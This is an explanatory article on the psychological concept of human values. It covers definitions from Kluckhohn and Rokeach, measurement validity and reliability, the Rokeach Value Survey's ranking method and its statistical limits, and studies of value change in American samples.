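# Human values: what they are, how they are measured, and whether the concept is coherent

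## Three meanings of "value" and three questions about coherence

In psychology and sociology, a person's values are the abstract goals and ways of acting, such as freedom, security or honesty, that they consider worth pursuing across situations. People cite values to explain choices in politics, religion, work and child rearing. Researchers usually measure values by asking people how important various words or statements are to them. Much of the modern field builds on the work of the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 described a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting or state of existence is preferable to its opposite.

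People have doubted the concept of values for almost as long as they have used it. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, points out that because researchers rely so heavily on self-reports, questions persist about whether values are "real", meaning whether anyone can show that they cause behaviour. Interest in the subject has also declined in the past because critics could not tell whether a finding was due to values or to related factors such as attitudes, social norms or situational pressure. The word "value" adds to the difficulty because it has several meanings, and researchers and ordinary speakers switch between them without saying so.

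### The worth, the thing and the principle

Suppose that Ana, a bookkeeper, notices that a supplier has undercharged her firm by a thousand pounds, and that she tells the supplier.

In the sentence "honesty has great value", value means the worth of a thing, which can be high or low. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, distinguishes this singular "value", a quality that an object has or that people attribute to it, from the plural "values" that interest most psychologists. Economists have mostly used the singular and, according to *Values Theory and Research*, say that objects have value and people have preferences.

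The onlooker might also say that honesty is one of Ana's values and mean honesty itself, the thing she prizes. Kilmann (2018) lists several older definitions of this sort. The broadest of them is from the sociologist Howard Becker, who defined values as "any object of any need". By that definition, bread is a value to a hungry man just as honesty is a value to Ana.

The word may also refer to the principle by which Ana judges. She thinks nobody should profit from another person's mistake, acts on that belief, and would think less of a colleague who kept quiet. Williams and Albert's *Values* (2018) treats this sense, value as a criterion, as usually the more important one for social science. Such a principle is also more general than a rule of conduct. The principle "be honest" gives Ana no real guidance until she knows what counts as honest in a particular case, such as whether she must also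 mention a discount that the supplier forgot to withdraw.

All three senses are involved when Ana marks honesty as "very important" on a questionnaire. Her mark records the worth she assigns to a named thing, and the researcher takes it as evidence that she judges by a principle. That inference can be wrong, because a swindler might sincerely give honesty the same high mark on the grounds that he does better among honest people, yet never apply it to his own conduct.

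### From Spranger's types to Kluckhohn's definition

The word "value" came into social science from economics by way of German philosophy, and the first well-known questionnaire about values also had a German source. The philosopher and psychologist Eduard Spranger had proposed six types of person, each with a dominant concern: the theoretical (truth), the economic (usefulness), the aesthetic (beauty), the social (other people), the political (power) and the religious. He meant these as ideal types and regarded actual people as mixtures of them. In 1931 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon, who thought a person's values were the key to seeing their personality as a whole, turned the six types into a test called the *Study of Values*.

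*Values Survey*, a short adaptation made to illustrate Allport's theory, shows the format of the original. In one item, respondents rank four aims by how important they should be to a good government: aid for the poor and sick, the growth of manufacturing and trade, higher ethical principles in policy, and power and respect among nations. Someone who consistently favors the trade answer and its counterparts in other items scores as strongly economic. Scores are relative, since a person can raise one concern only by lowering another.

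A later edition of *Study of Values*, by Allport, Vernon and Lindzey, gives the test's purpose as measuring "the relative prominence of six basic interests or motives in personality". Interests and motives are not obviously the same as values in any of the three senses above. A woman may find politics absorbing without treating power as a principle to live by. *The social psychology of values* (Butler, 1940) likewise described the instrument as a test of "interests, or values". Butler thought Spranger's types were well chosen on the whole, and found the religious and aesthetic types the most satisfactory and the social values the least.

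Anthropologists wanted a definition of value that would apply to groups as well as individuals, and Clyde Kluckhohn of Harvard gave them an influential one in 1951. As quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, he defined a value as a conception "of the desirable", explicit or implicit, that belongs to an individual or a group and influences the selection among available ways, means and ends of action. The most important word is "desirable", because people desire many things that they do not think they ought to desire. Ana may have strongly wanted to keep the thousand pounds while disapproving of that wish.

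Kluckhohn therefore added the condition that the person must feel or consider the preference justified, whether on moral grounds, by reasoning or by aesthetic judgement. If Smith simply likes spinach better than broccoli, he has a preference, which becomes a value by Kluckhohn's definition if he defends spinach for its vitamins. This condition separates values from mere likings, but the spinach example suggests that it may be rather easy to meet, since people can usually find a reason for what they already like.

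In another respect the definition is strict. Williams and Albert note that it excludes purely hedonic values, the pursuit of pleasure as such, and they prefer to start from a broader conception to avoid missing anything relevant. The disagreement matters in practice because Rokeach later put pleasure on his list of values. A respondent who ranks it highly satisfies Kluckhohn's condition only if he thinks pleasure is a proper thing to want, and a researcher cannot tell that from the ranking alone.

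Defining "value" did not give researchers a way to compare values. From 1949 to 1955, Kluckhohn's Harvard project studied five communities living under similar ecological conditions in western New Mexico: Navaho, Zuni, Spanish-American, Mormon and Texan. The researchers produced sophisticated descriptions of each community's values, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, anthropologists remember the project as a failure because the researchers found no way to compare one value system with another. Some critics blame the lack of any account of how values relate to one another, while others blame the difficulty of deciding how many values an analysis should include.

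### Constructs, reliability and validity

Nobody can observe the importance Ana gives to honesty the way they can observe her height. Psychologists call such an unobserved quality a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

Their main illustration is an imaginary test of anxiety. Suppose that students' scores on the test correlate .50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed an examination. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means that they agree perfectly.) This shows only that the test predicts sweating. If the researcher claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic could reply that it could instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might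 sweat when they fail. The researcher needs more evidence to decide between these explanations. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the scores also rise with other people's ratings of how tense the students are and have almost no relation to the students' career aims.

Validity is easy to confuse with reliability. A test is valid if it measures its construct, and reliable if its results agree with those of a repeat or a near copy of the test. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is perfectly reliable but wrong. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put the two on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring the same quality and validity as agreement between very different ones. Butler had called the *Study of Values* fairly reliable because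 its scores were related to people's occupations. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, that is evidence of validity, because occupation is a fact from outside the test.

They also divided validity into two demands. Convergent validity is agreement between independent measures of one construct, as when a written test and a parent's report identify the same children as shy. Discriminant validity is separation from measures of other constructs, and a test can lack it even if it seems sound in other respects. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at between .23 and .31, but with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at between .29 and .48. The three parts were related at least as strongly to general ability as to one another, so the data gave no ground for treating social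 intelligence as a separate quality.

Measures of honesty failed both demands in one early study. Campbell and Fiske reprinted results from this 1934 study, in which schoolchildren judged one another's honesty, courtesy, poise and "school drive", and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same qualities. The peer judgements of honesty had a good reliability of .80, but they correlated .12 with the honesty score from the association test and .78 with the same peers' judgements of school drive. Children who seemed hard-working also seemed honest, probably because the judges were recording a general good impression.

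The correlation of .12 is low partly because the association test's honesty scale had a reliability of only .38. But low reliability cannot fully explain it, because two measures of exactly the same thing with these reliabilities can be expected to correlate at about .55, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

The study concerned how honest children are, not how much they value honesty. The warning still applies to values, because most value questionnaires rely on self-report alone, and people may have a consistent style of answering as well as consistent values. Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several qualities by several methods and compare all the correlations. Later researchers have revised the statistics more than the idea. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a paper for the framework's 65th anniversary, extends the framework while keeping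 the conceptual strengths of the original guidelines.

### Is the concept coherent?

People who ask whether the concept of values is coherent may be asking any of three questions, and answering one settles less about the others than it seems to.

A definition of "value" has *conceptual coherence* if one kind of thing could meet all its conditions. Kluckhohn required a value to involve thought, feeling and an influence on selection all at once. A single state of mind may do all three, or the word may cover several different states.

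*Coherence of measures* is about whether different methods of measuring values agree with one another (convergent validity) and whether they capture something that measures of attitudes, traits and goals miss (discriminant validity).

*Consistency within a person* is the question of whether Ana's values fit together and stay much the same from one month or situation to the next.

Measurement can come well before theory, as it did with temperature. According to Cronbach and Meehl, people began with the vague notion that some things feel hotter than others. They found that a column of mercury rose and fell roughly with the sensation, that observers agreed on the readings, and that the readings behaved more regularly than the sensation had. Physicists worked out a theory that explained why only afterwards. So a muddled definition of values would not by itself discredit the questionnaires, but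 it would be a reason to check carefully whether they show the same growing regularity.

Social intelligence had the opposite problem. The idea that some people have a special gift for understanding others is logically consistent, but Thorndike's results showed that one test had not isolated such a gift.

Stability can also mislead. The sum of an adult's shoe size and vocabulary test score will hardly change from year to year, but it does not measure any one thing. Conversely, a person's mood may swing within a day, but nobody concludes that moods do not exist or cannot be measured. A person's values may also conflict. Ana may value both honesty and loyalty to her employer, and the supplier's mistake sets the two against each other. Williams and Albert regard such conflicts as not unusual and think behaviour rarely follows a single value for long. If anything, a conflict of this sort presupposes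 that values exist, so it is not evidence against them.

Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different questions. Conceptual coherence is mostly a matter for argument, although data can matter in marginal cases. If the features in the definition never occurred together in anyone, the definition would be consistent but describe nothing. Rankings, ratings and comparisons with attitudes, traits and goals bear on the coherence of measures, as do checks of questionnaires against other sources. Williams and Albert list as sources people's own testimony, their choices, the assumptions implicit in what they say, and the conduct that a group rewards or punishes. They hold that these sources are more reliable the more they agree.

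The useful evidence on whether a person's values are consistent comes from repeated testing, records of behaviour in different situations, and experiments in which researchers try to shift a value or bring it to mind. Twin studies, which compare identical with fraternal pairs, provide evidence about whether something lasting underlies the scores, but not about whether it should be called a value.

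Some findings bear on two questions at once. If Ana ranks honesty second in March and ninth in June, she may have changed her mind, or the questionnaire may be unreliable. The two rankings alone aren't enough to tell which.

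## Rokeach's theory of values

Milton Rokeach (1918–1988) studied beliefs before he turned to values. His early work was on dogmatism, a general resistance to changing one's mind. Green (1990), in *The concept of value*, credits this work with correcting a bias in research that had looked for authoritarian personalities only on the political right. By the late 1960s Rokeach was arguing that social psychology should centre on values instead of attitudes, because each person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values that lie behind them. He made this case in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Values* (1968) and developed it into a full theory in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973).

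### The definition

In his 1973 book, Rokeach defines a value as "an enduring belief" that a way of behaving (a "mode of conduct") or a condition of life or of the world (an "end-state of existence") is "personally or socially preferable" to its opposite. Schnell quotes this definition in work on attitudes to abortion.

An earlier version of Rokeach's definition was more demanding. Hollen, in *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a master's thesis that Rokeach supervised in 1967, quotes a manuscript in which values concern how one "ought or ought not to behave" or an end-state "worth attaining". "Preferable" is weaker than "ought", because a man can think a comfortable life preferable to an uncomfortable one without thinking that anybody ought to live comfortably. The weaker word allows comfort and pleasure to count as values, which Kluckhohn's definition did not easily allow.

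The word "enduring" excludes passing moods and wishes. A New Year's resolution to live adventurously that is forgotten by February is not a value. Values are not permanent in Rokeach's account, since education and social change can alter them. He traced their endurance to childhood, when parents teach each value as an absolute. They tell a child to be honest, for example, without listing exceptions. The child meets cases in which honesty competes with something else only later, and then learns which to put first.

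Rokeach defined "belief" broadly. Hollen quotes his definition as "any simple proposition, conscious or unconscious" that an observer can infer from what a person says or does, and that could follow the words "I believe that". Green lists the four kinds of belief that Rokeach distinguished, and Ana holds one of each. She believes that the supplier has undercharged her firm (descriptive), that the supplier's goods are good (evaluative), that honest customers get better service (causal), and that one should be honest (prescriptive). Only a prescriptive belief can be a value, so approving of something, however warmly, is not enough. Because beliefs may be unconscious, a person could hold a value that he would never report on a questionnaire.

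Rokeach limited values to conduct and end-states, which excluded objects and people. Bread, a value by Becker's definition, is therefore not one by Rokeach's. Ordinary people do not always limit values in this way. When the psychologist M. Brewster Smith asked people in the 1940s what they thought was important in life, their answers included world peace and decency, but also education, getting ahead at work, and sports and hobbies. Hollen observes that asking such open questions leads to a much more concrete idea of values, as things people strive for.

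Rokeach's definition compares a value only with its opposite. Honesty is compared with dishonesty, not with politeness or ambition, so nearly everyone could hold all of Rokeach's values at once. Most of his research depends on the order of importance, which comes from a second concept, the *value system*, in which each person ranks their values. Some values also lack a clear opposite. The opposite of an exciting life might be boredom, which few people want, or calm, which many do, so whether someone counts as valuing excitement may depend on which opposite they have in mind.

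The phrase "personally or socially" causes more trouble. Rokeach saw that calling something preferable raises the question "for whom?", and he allowed that people may apply a value to themselves, to others, or to both. For example, a businessman may favour competition among his suppliers but protection for his own firm. By this definition, a swindler who wants everyone else to be honest holds honesty as a value.

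A definition can contain an "or" and still be coherent, such as defining a parent as a mother or a father. But values that people apply to themselves should lead to different behaviour from values that they only demand of others, and a single ranking of honesty does not show which kind a person holds. A man who applies honesty to himself should hand back the extra change that a cashier gives him by mistake, while one who only demands it of others should complain when he gets too little.

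"Socially preferable" could also mean preferred by society. According to *Values Theory and Research*, Smith and Schwartz suggested in 1997 that researchers should ask people separately which values prevail in their culture. People could answer that question even if they reject those values. Values can also be confused with norms. *Social Values and Norms* defines a value as a belief about whether behaviour is desirable, and a norm as a belief about whether it is acceptable. Someone who ranks obedience highly because his neighbours expect it may be reporting a norm.

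### The belief system and the self

Rokeach used the term *belief system* for everything a person believes about the physical world, the social world and the self, and he arranged it in layers. In Green's account of the theory, countless single beliefs combine into thousands of attitudes. The attitudes depend on dozens of values about conduct, which serve a smaller number of values about end-states. The person's conceptions of himself or herself are at the centre.

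A change near the centre should spread outwards because more depends on it. Suppose a man who has always cared little for equality comes to rank it near the top. His old ranking supported his views on inheritance tax, private schools and his company's pay scales, and his new one may conflict with all of them. If he had changed his mind only about inheritance tax, perhaps after reading how it affects farms, his other two views could have stayed the same. Rokeach therefore expected values to be harder to change than attitudes, and changes in them to last longer.

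This reasoning assumes that people notice such conflicts and try to remove them. The assumption need not be extreme, since Hollen allows for contradictions within a value system if the person could resolve them when they arise. But Green doubts that belief systems are as well organised as Rokeach supposed, and someone who never thinks about equality and private schools together has no reason to revise his view of either.

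Hollen assumes that a change in one value will affect related values, but some of this apparent spread also comes from the ranking itself. If equality rises from ninth place to second, the seven values previously ranked second to eighth each fall one place, even if the person cares about them as much as before. Only changes outside the list, in the person's attitudes or conduct, can show that the change has really spread.

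Rokeach put the self at the centre because he thought people try to maintain a view of themselves as moral and competent. When they notice that something they do or believe contradicts this view, they become dissatisfied with themselves and tend to change. He later based experiments on the idea.

This explanation is somewhat circular. A woman can find herself immoral only by some standard, and her values are supposed to supply the standards. If honesty means nothing to her, lying will not trouble her. So her values help determine what threatens her view of herself, while the need to protect that view is supposed to explain her values. Rokeach could reply that society supplies the first standards, and that self and values shape each other from then on. He thought that the aims of the self come largely from social demands. This is a plausible account of how people acquire their values, but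 it leaves it less clear that one layer lies deeper than the other.

Rokeach's theory also needs the self to help explain how a belief can move anyone to act. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that a belief alone cannot. A man who does not care about his health may believe that vegetables would make him healthier and have no desire to eat them. Likewise, Ana could believe that honesty is preferable and have no desire to be honest.

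Rokeach answered that values involve feeling and a readiness to act as well as thought, and that people maintain their self-esteem by living up to them. On the self-esteem account, Ana's belief explains why she told the supplier about the mistake only when combined with her wish to think well of herself. The wish motivates her, and the belief determines which act would satisfy it. This theory is consistent, but it makes a value only part of a motive, and the definition omits the other part. *Values Theory and Research* adopts a later definition by Smith and Schwartz, who describe values as beliefs that become "infused with feeling" when activated. Their definition includes the feeling but doesn't explain where it comes from.

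### One set of values in many orders

Rokeach assumed that people everywhere hold the same small set of values but rank them differently. Needs, upbringing and culture would affect how people rank the values, not which values they hold. If he was right, researchers could compare any two value systems, which Kluckhohn's Harvard project had been unable to do.

The assumption still allows people to rank their values in many different ways. Rokeach's survey, described in the next section, has two lists of eighteen values. Each list can be put in 18 × 17 × 16 × … × 1 different orders, or about 6.4 quadrillion, which is far more than the number of people.

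The assumption is difficult to test by asking people to rank values, though. Someone with no interest in salvation still has to rank it, and eighteenth place looks the same whether he values it slightly or not at all. As Hollen points out, a ranking shows which values a person thinks are more important than others, but strictly speaking it cannot show that he thinks any of them are important.

Better evidence would come from methods that let people name their own values, or from lists that different researchers reach independently. Hollen notes that the answers to Smith's open question were remarkably similar to twelve values that an earlier researcher, Woodruff, had used in a test about personal problems. Both lists include home life and security. This similarity is some evidence that people have common concerns, but it does not show that everyone shares the particular values Rokeach listed.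 Green reports that Rokeach admitted selecting his items partly by intuition and accepted that other researchers might have compiled a different list. Rokeach was content for people to judge the survey by how useful and consistent its results were.

Rokeach also held that people use the order of their values to settle conflicts. Someone who ranked their values in a definite order, and knew exactly how each option would serve each value, could work out the correct choice.

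A ranking alone is not enough to settle a conflict among several values. Suppose a person ranks being honest first, loving second, polite third and cheerful fourth. His elderly father has spent ten years writing a novel that isn't good, and asks him whether it is. The truth would serve honesty, and a kind lie would serve the other three values. If the weights are 10, 9, 8 and 7, the lie scores 24 and the truth 10. If they are 30, 9, 8 and 7, the truth scores 30 and the lie 24, although the ranking is the same. The ranking could decide the matter without weights only if no amount of a lower value ever outweighed any amount of a higher one, and then the smallest gain in honesty would justify any amount of unkindness.

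### Terminal and instrumental values

Rokeach distinguished *terminal values*, which concern end-states such as freedom, equality and salvation, from *instrumental values*, which concern conduct, such as being honest, obedient or broad-minded.

Rokeach divided both terminal and instrumental values into two kinds. Terminal values may be personal, like salvation, or social, like a world at peace. Instrumental values may concern morality, like being honest, or competence, like being logical. This second division matches people's desire to see themselves as moral and competent. Rokeach expected people to feel guilty when they lie and ashamed of being inadequate when they reason badly. A teaching exercise from the University of Colorado asks people to choose five instrumental values and see whether they lean towards morality or competence.

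Rokeach's distinction between terminal and instrumental values depends on what a value is about, not on why a person holds it. It therefore differs from the older philosophical distinction that the names suggest, between what is good in itself, such as happiness, and what is good as a means to something else, such as money. Someone may value honesty for its own sake, but it is still an instrumental value in Rokeach's sense because it is a way of behaving. If a shopkeeper values honesty only because it brings customers back, it is instrumental in both senses. A person can also hold a terminal value as a means, as when a politician wants a comfortable life chiefly because it impresses donors.

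Rokeach confused matters by also holding that instrumental values serve terminal ones. In Hollen's exposition, instrumental values are less important than terminal values, and any instrumental value may serve any terminal value. If serving a terminal value were part of the definition of an instrumental value, someone who would tell the truth whatever the consequences would not hold honesty as an instrumental value, which can hardly be what Rokeach intended.

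It makes more sense as a further claim about how people's values usually work, but then it needs evidence. The survey cannot show that terminal values are more important, because respondents rank the two lists separately and never compare an instrumental value such as honesty with a terminal value such as freedom. Hollen had students complete both lists twice, seven weeks apart, and those whose terminal rankings stayed steady had slightly steadier instrumental rankings too. Such a weak link fits many views of how the lists are related, especially since Hollen thought most of the instability came from the ranking scales, not the students.

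### Freedom, equality and four ideologies

Rokeach also applied his theory to politics. He proposed that the fundamental difference between the main ideologies of the twentieth century is how highly they rank two terminal values.

| Ideology | Freedom | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic socialism | High | High |
| Laissez-faire capitalism | High | Low |
| Communism | Low | High |
| Fascism | Low | Low |

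In Rokeach's scheme, communists and fascists differ over equality but both rank freedom low, which accounts for both their hostility to each other and their resemblance. A single line from left to right places them at opposite ends.

Rokeach looked for support in political writings by counting favourable and unfavourable mentions of each value in samples from socialist authors, Hitler, Lenin and the conservative American senator Barry Goldwater. Freedom and equality both ranked near the top for the socialists and near the bottom for Hitler. Goldwater's sample had freedom at the top and equality near the bottom, and Lenin's had the reverse.

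The results fit the table very well, but Rokeach had picked these authors as clear representatives of the four positions. The method also works poorly for words whose meaning is disputed. A communist who attacks "bourgeois freedom" may think he is defending real freedom.

Ordinary Americans fit the scheme less neatly. According to *Values Theory and Research*, both men and women in Rokeach's national sample gave freedom a high priority, so disagreement about freedom could explain little of their political differences. People who valued equality, however, were more concerned about the welfare of black Americans and the poor. Rokeach concluded that differences in American politics lay mostly along the equality dimension.

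In *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, Tetlock (1984) tested whether moderate socialists reason in the most complex way, as Rokeach's model implies they should. In the model, moderate socialists value both freedom and equality highly, and these values often conflict, particularly over economic policy. Politicians who rank one far above the other can deal with the conflict easily by playing down the value they care less about, but those who rank both highly have to distinguish a policy's effects on each and find a way to trade them off.

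Tetlock used transcripts of confidential interviews that the political scientist Robert Putnam had held with members of Parliament in 1967. He took ten paragraphs from each of 89 politicians, and coders who did not know the hypotheses or the speakers' identities scored each paragraph from 1 to 7. A statement that Britain had lived beyond its means and must simply spend less scored 1. An explanation of how the balance between welfare spending and private investment depended on the pound, trade and unemployment scored 7.

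Moderate socialists scored highest, followed by moderate conservatives. Extreme socialists and extreme conservatives scored lowest and did not differ significantly from each other. These results count against the rival view that rigid thinking is found mainly on the right. They also fit the value model better than a simple contrast between moderates and extremists, which would not explain why moderate socialists outscored moderate conservatives.

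Tetlock's results support Rokeach only indirectly, because he did not use the politicians' own rankings of freedom and equality. He grouped them by their views on public ownership of industry and relied on Rokeach's model for the values that went with each group. Labour was also in government in 1967, and having to defend real decisions may have made its moderates sound more complex. That cannot fully explain the results, since moderate conservatives also scored higher than extreme ones, and both were in opposition. The sample had no fascists, so it did not test the combination of low freedom and low equality.

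Research on British voters also points to two dimensions, but raises a doubt about what "freedom" means. *Measuring values in the British electorate* proposes a socialist to laissez-faire dimension, which it interprets as concerning equality, and a libertarian to authoritarian dimension, which it interprets as concerning personal freedom. A voter who wants low taxes and strict censorship would be laissez-faire on the first and authoritarian on the second. Because he favors economic freedom but opposes personal freedom, it is hard to say where he should rank "freedom" on Rokeach's list. This ambiguity may partly explain why freedom distinguished Americans so poorly.

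Green reviews two other findings that bear on the model. Phillips and Harding analysed British answers to a large European survey about 22 morally debatable issues. They found, among other groups, left-wing radicals who tended to value social equality over individual freedom and so would belong near the communist corner of Rokeach's table. Feather compared people's rankings on Rokeach's survey with their scores on a general measure of conservatism, and found that half of the values correlated significantly with conservatism in both of his samples. Freedom and equality might still be enough to tell one ideology from another, but a researcher who asked only about those two would miss many of the differences between conservatives' values and other people's.

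## Ranking studies with the Rokeach Value Survey

Rokeach designed the Rokeach Value Survey to measure how people rank their values. The questionnaire has two alphabetical lists of 18 values each. Respondents rank each list separately, from 1 for the value that matters most to them as a guiding principle in their lives to 18 for the one that matters least.

| List | The eighteen values |
|---|---|
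| Terminal | A comfortable life, an exciting life, a sense of accomplishment, a world at peace, a world of beauty, equality, family security, freedom, happiness, inner harmony, mature love, national security, pleasure, salvation, self-respect, social recognition, true friendship, wisdom |
| Instrumental | Ambitious, broad-minded, capable, cheerful, clean, courageous, forgiving, helpful, honest, imaginative, independent, intellectual, logical, loving, obedient, polite, responsible, self-controlled |

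A short explanation follows each value. *Rokeach Values Survey*, the University of Colorado's teaching version, defines equality as "brotherhood and equal opportunity for all" and freedom as "independence and free choice".

This method is more direct than that of the *Study of Values*, which infers a person's values from their preferences on many questions. Hollen cites an objection to the older approach: two people may be equally interested in civil rights because of entirely different values. Ranking the values themselves avoids that problem, but it relies on people knowing what their values are. Allport and Vernon had reason to doubt that they do, because the correlations between scores on their test and ratings by the respondents themselves and by judges ranged from .06 to .69. They attributed the discrepancies to the raters' unfamiliarity with the six concepts.

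### How Rokeach chose the values

Rokeach started with several hundred candidate values, taken from the literature and from suggestions by about 130 people. He and his colleagues then shortened the list in stages. Hollen gives the criteria they used for the first pilot version, from 1966, which had only twelve values in each list. They removed values that meant much the same as another value or correlated highly with it, values that nearly everyone ranked very high or very low, and values that did not distinguish between known groups of students.

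These criteria suit a survey for comparing groups, but they make the survey a poor guide to what people value most. If every respondent ranked health first, the second criterion would remove it, because it would not show how respondents differ. The Colorado version replaces happiness with health and cheerful with loyal, so the original choice of values was evidently open to revision.

The pilot results did not determine the final list either. The researchers dropped forgiving, responsible and self-disciplined from the second pilot version because these values had failed to distinguish between groups. Yet the final list includes forgiving, responsible and self-controlled, which hardly differs from self-disciplined. In 1993, Gibbins and Walker objected in *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey* that Rokeach's criteria for reducing the list were inadequate.

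### How steady a person's ranking is

Suppose that Ana ranks six of the instrumental values in March and again seven weeks later.

| Value | First rank | Second rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsible | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Loving | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad-minded | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Polite | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ambitious | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two such rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, or rho:

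ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and Σd² is the sum of the last column. Ana's differences give Σd² = 10, and n(n² − 1) is 6 × 35 = 210, so rho is 1 − 60/210, or .71. Rho is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Because the formula squares the differences, one value that moves three places lowers rho as much as nine values that move one place each.

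Hollen calculated rho for 210 students who ranked the first pilot lists twice, seven weeks apart. The median was .65 for both lists. Another 218 students ranked the second pilot version, and their medians were .69 for terminal values and .62 for instrumental ones. Rankings can change a lot at this level of correlation. Hollen points out that rho would be .62 if each of the twelve values moved three places. Individual students' correlations ranged from −.34, closer to a reversal than to agreement, to .99.

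Other tests of values gave more consistent results. The later edition of the *Study of Values* had an average retest correlation of .89 after one month and .88 after two. Its scores combine answers to many questions, which partly cancels out chance errors, whereas each value in Rokeach's survey gets a single rank. Rokeach's final lists of eighteen values were more reliable than the pilot lists. In *The Nature of Human Values*, he reported median correlations of roughly .7 to .8, with terminal values again more stable than instrumental ones.

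Hollen expected that explaining the values would improve the pilot lists. The first version gave only the values' names, and some students said informally that these were ambiguous. In the second version he added short phrases, such as "neat, tidy" after "clean". The terminal rankings did not become significantly more stable, and the instrumental rankings became significantly less stable. The researchers had also replaced five instrumental values, but this does not seem to explain the drop. The replaced values included the three least stable on the old list, and five of the six that stayed the same became less stable.

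Hollen thinks this happened because the phrases made every value sound good. A student who took "intellectual" to mean cold and bookish could put it near the bottom, but "intelligent, rational" is harder to place below "calm, willing to wait". If he is right, the first version's rankings were stable partly because students read some of the words unfavourably and ranked those values low. A less ambiguous survey could therefore be less reliable but more valid.

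Some values moved much less than others. Salvation typically moved about half a place in both versions, while wisdom moved about two. Presumably, students either believed in salvation or did not, and had little reason to rank it in the middle. The values a student had ranked first or last also moved less than the rest, whichever values they were. On the first terminal list, the top value typically moved about half a place, the sixth about two and a half, and the last a third of a place.

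This pattern is good evidence that the students were not just answering at random. If their second rankings had been random, a value from the top of the list would typically have moved five or six places and one from the middle only about three. Instead, values at the top moved less than those in the middle. The students seem to have known which values mattered most and least to them, but to have had no settled order for the rest.

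Why not? Hollen suggests that people may make everyday decisions without ever putting their values into words, and that a value may mean little to them without a situation to apply it to. He also notes that a complete order seems to require a person to have faced a conflict between every pair of values at some time. Eighteen values make 153 pairs, and some of these rarely conflict. Hollen compares ranking wisdom against a world of beauty to ranking vegetables and flavours of ice cream on one scale. Perhaps people have one order for personal values and another for social values, with no definite relation between the two. (Whether values can be fully ordered even in principle is a philosophical question.)

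Students who said they cared very much about the order they had given were hardly steadier in their rankings than those who said it made little difference, so indifference to the task does not seem to explain why some people's rankings were less steady. Hollen concluded that the pilot lists were reliable enough to tell groups apart but not to correlate individuals' rankings with other measures. Chance errors in individual rankings tend to cancel out in the average of several hundred people, but they remain when a researcher uses one person's ranking to predict what that person will do.

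### Ranks that must add up to 171

Every respondent uses the same eighteen ranks, which add up to 171. Psychologists call scores with a fixed total for each person *ipsative*. Because the total is fixed, the scores show only how items rank relative to one another for that person.

The fixed total makes the items correlate negatively on average, whatever people value. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus a contribution from the correlation between each pair. If eighteen items all have variance v and an average correlation of r, their total has a variance of 18v + (18 × 17)rv. But the total is always 171, so its variance is zero, and r must be −1/17, or about −.06. With six values, r would be −1/5. A researcher who finds a weak negative correlation between two values therefore cannot tell how much of it comes from the ranking format.

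The fixed total also causes trouble for factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions to explain the correlations among many items. Seventeen of a person's ranks determine the eighteenth, so the standard methods do not apply. Ranking also constrains the loadings, which show how strongly each item is related to a dimension. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a study of how to ask parents about the qualities they want in a child, explains that the loadings on a dimension must sum to zero, so if some values load positively, others must load negatively. A researcher might find imaginative at one end of a dimension and obedient at the other and conclude that people who prize one reject the other, even though the ranking format made some such opposition inevitable.

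Statisticians had warned since the 1950s against using ordinary factor analysis on ranks, but many researchers did so anyway, and *The Measurement of Values for Children* names Rokeach as one of them. A modified method that allows for the fixed total of the ranks appeared in 1980.

Comparisons between people are also uncertain, because ranks show the order of each person's priorities but not how strongly they hold them. A man who cares strongly about equality, but even more about eight other values, ranks it ninth. A woman who cares only mildly about every value on the list may rank it third, although she cares less about equality than he does. The same problem affects comparisons between two groups, or of one country at two dates.

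### Did Americans' values change?

In 1968 and 1971, the National Opinion Research Center had national samples of Americans rank both lists. The Institute for Social Research collected rankings of the terminal list in 1974 and 1981. Two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the four sets of terminal rankings.

Inglehart (1985), in *Aggregate Stability and Individual-Level Flux in Mass Belief Systems*, responded to the political scientist Philip Converse, who had found that people's answers to political questions changed so much between interviews that many of them seemed to have no real opinions and to be answering at random. Inglehart agreed that individuals' rankings on Rokeach's survey were only modestly stable, but the national results hardly changed. If everyone had ranked the values at random, each value would have had an average rank of about 9.5, but some consistently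 ranked far above others. Inglehart concluded that most people do have lasting priorities and that a single survey question measures them imperfectly.

His argument is good evidence that answers are not purely random, but weaker evidence that individuals keep the same values, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If a thousand people move freedom from second place to tenth and another thousand move it from tenth to second, its average rank stays the same. People could also give similar answers because they share an idea of which values sound respectable. Inglehart therefore analysed several related questions together, as well as national averages, and found that the broader orientations behind them were much more stable than the answers to any one question.

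In *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981*, Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach (1989) acknowledged the stability that Inglehart had found but also saw dramatic changes in the same data. Equality had fallen more than any other value, which they found especially disturbing because earlier research had linked a high ranking of equality to antiracist and liberal attitudes.

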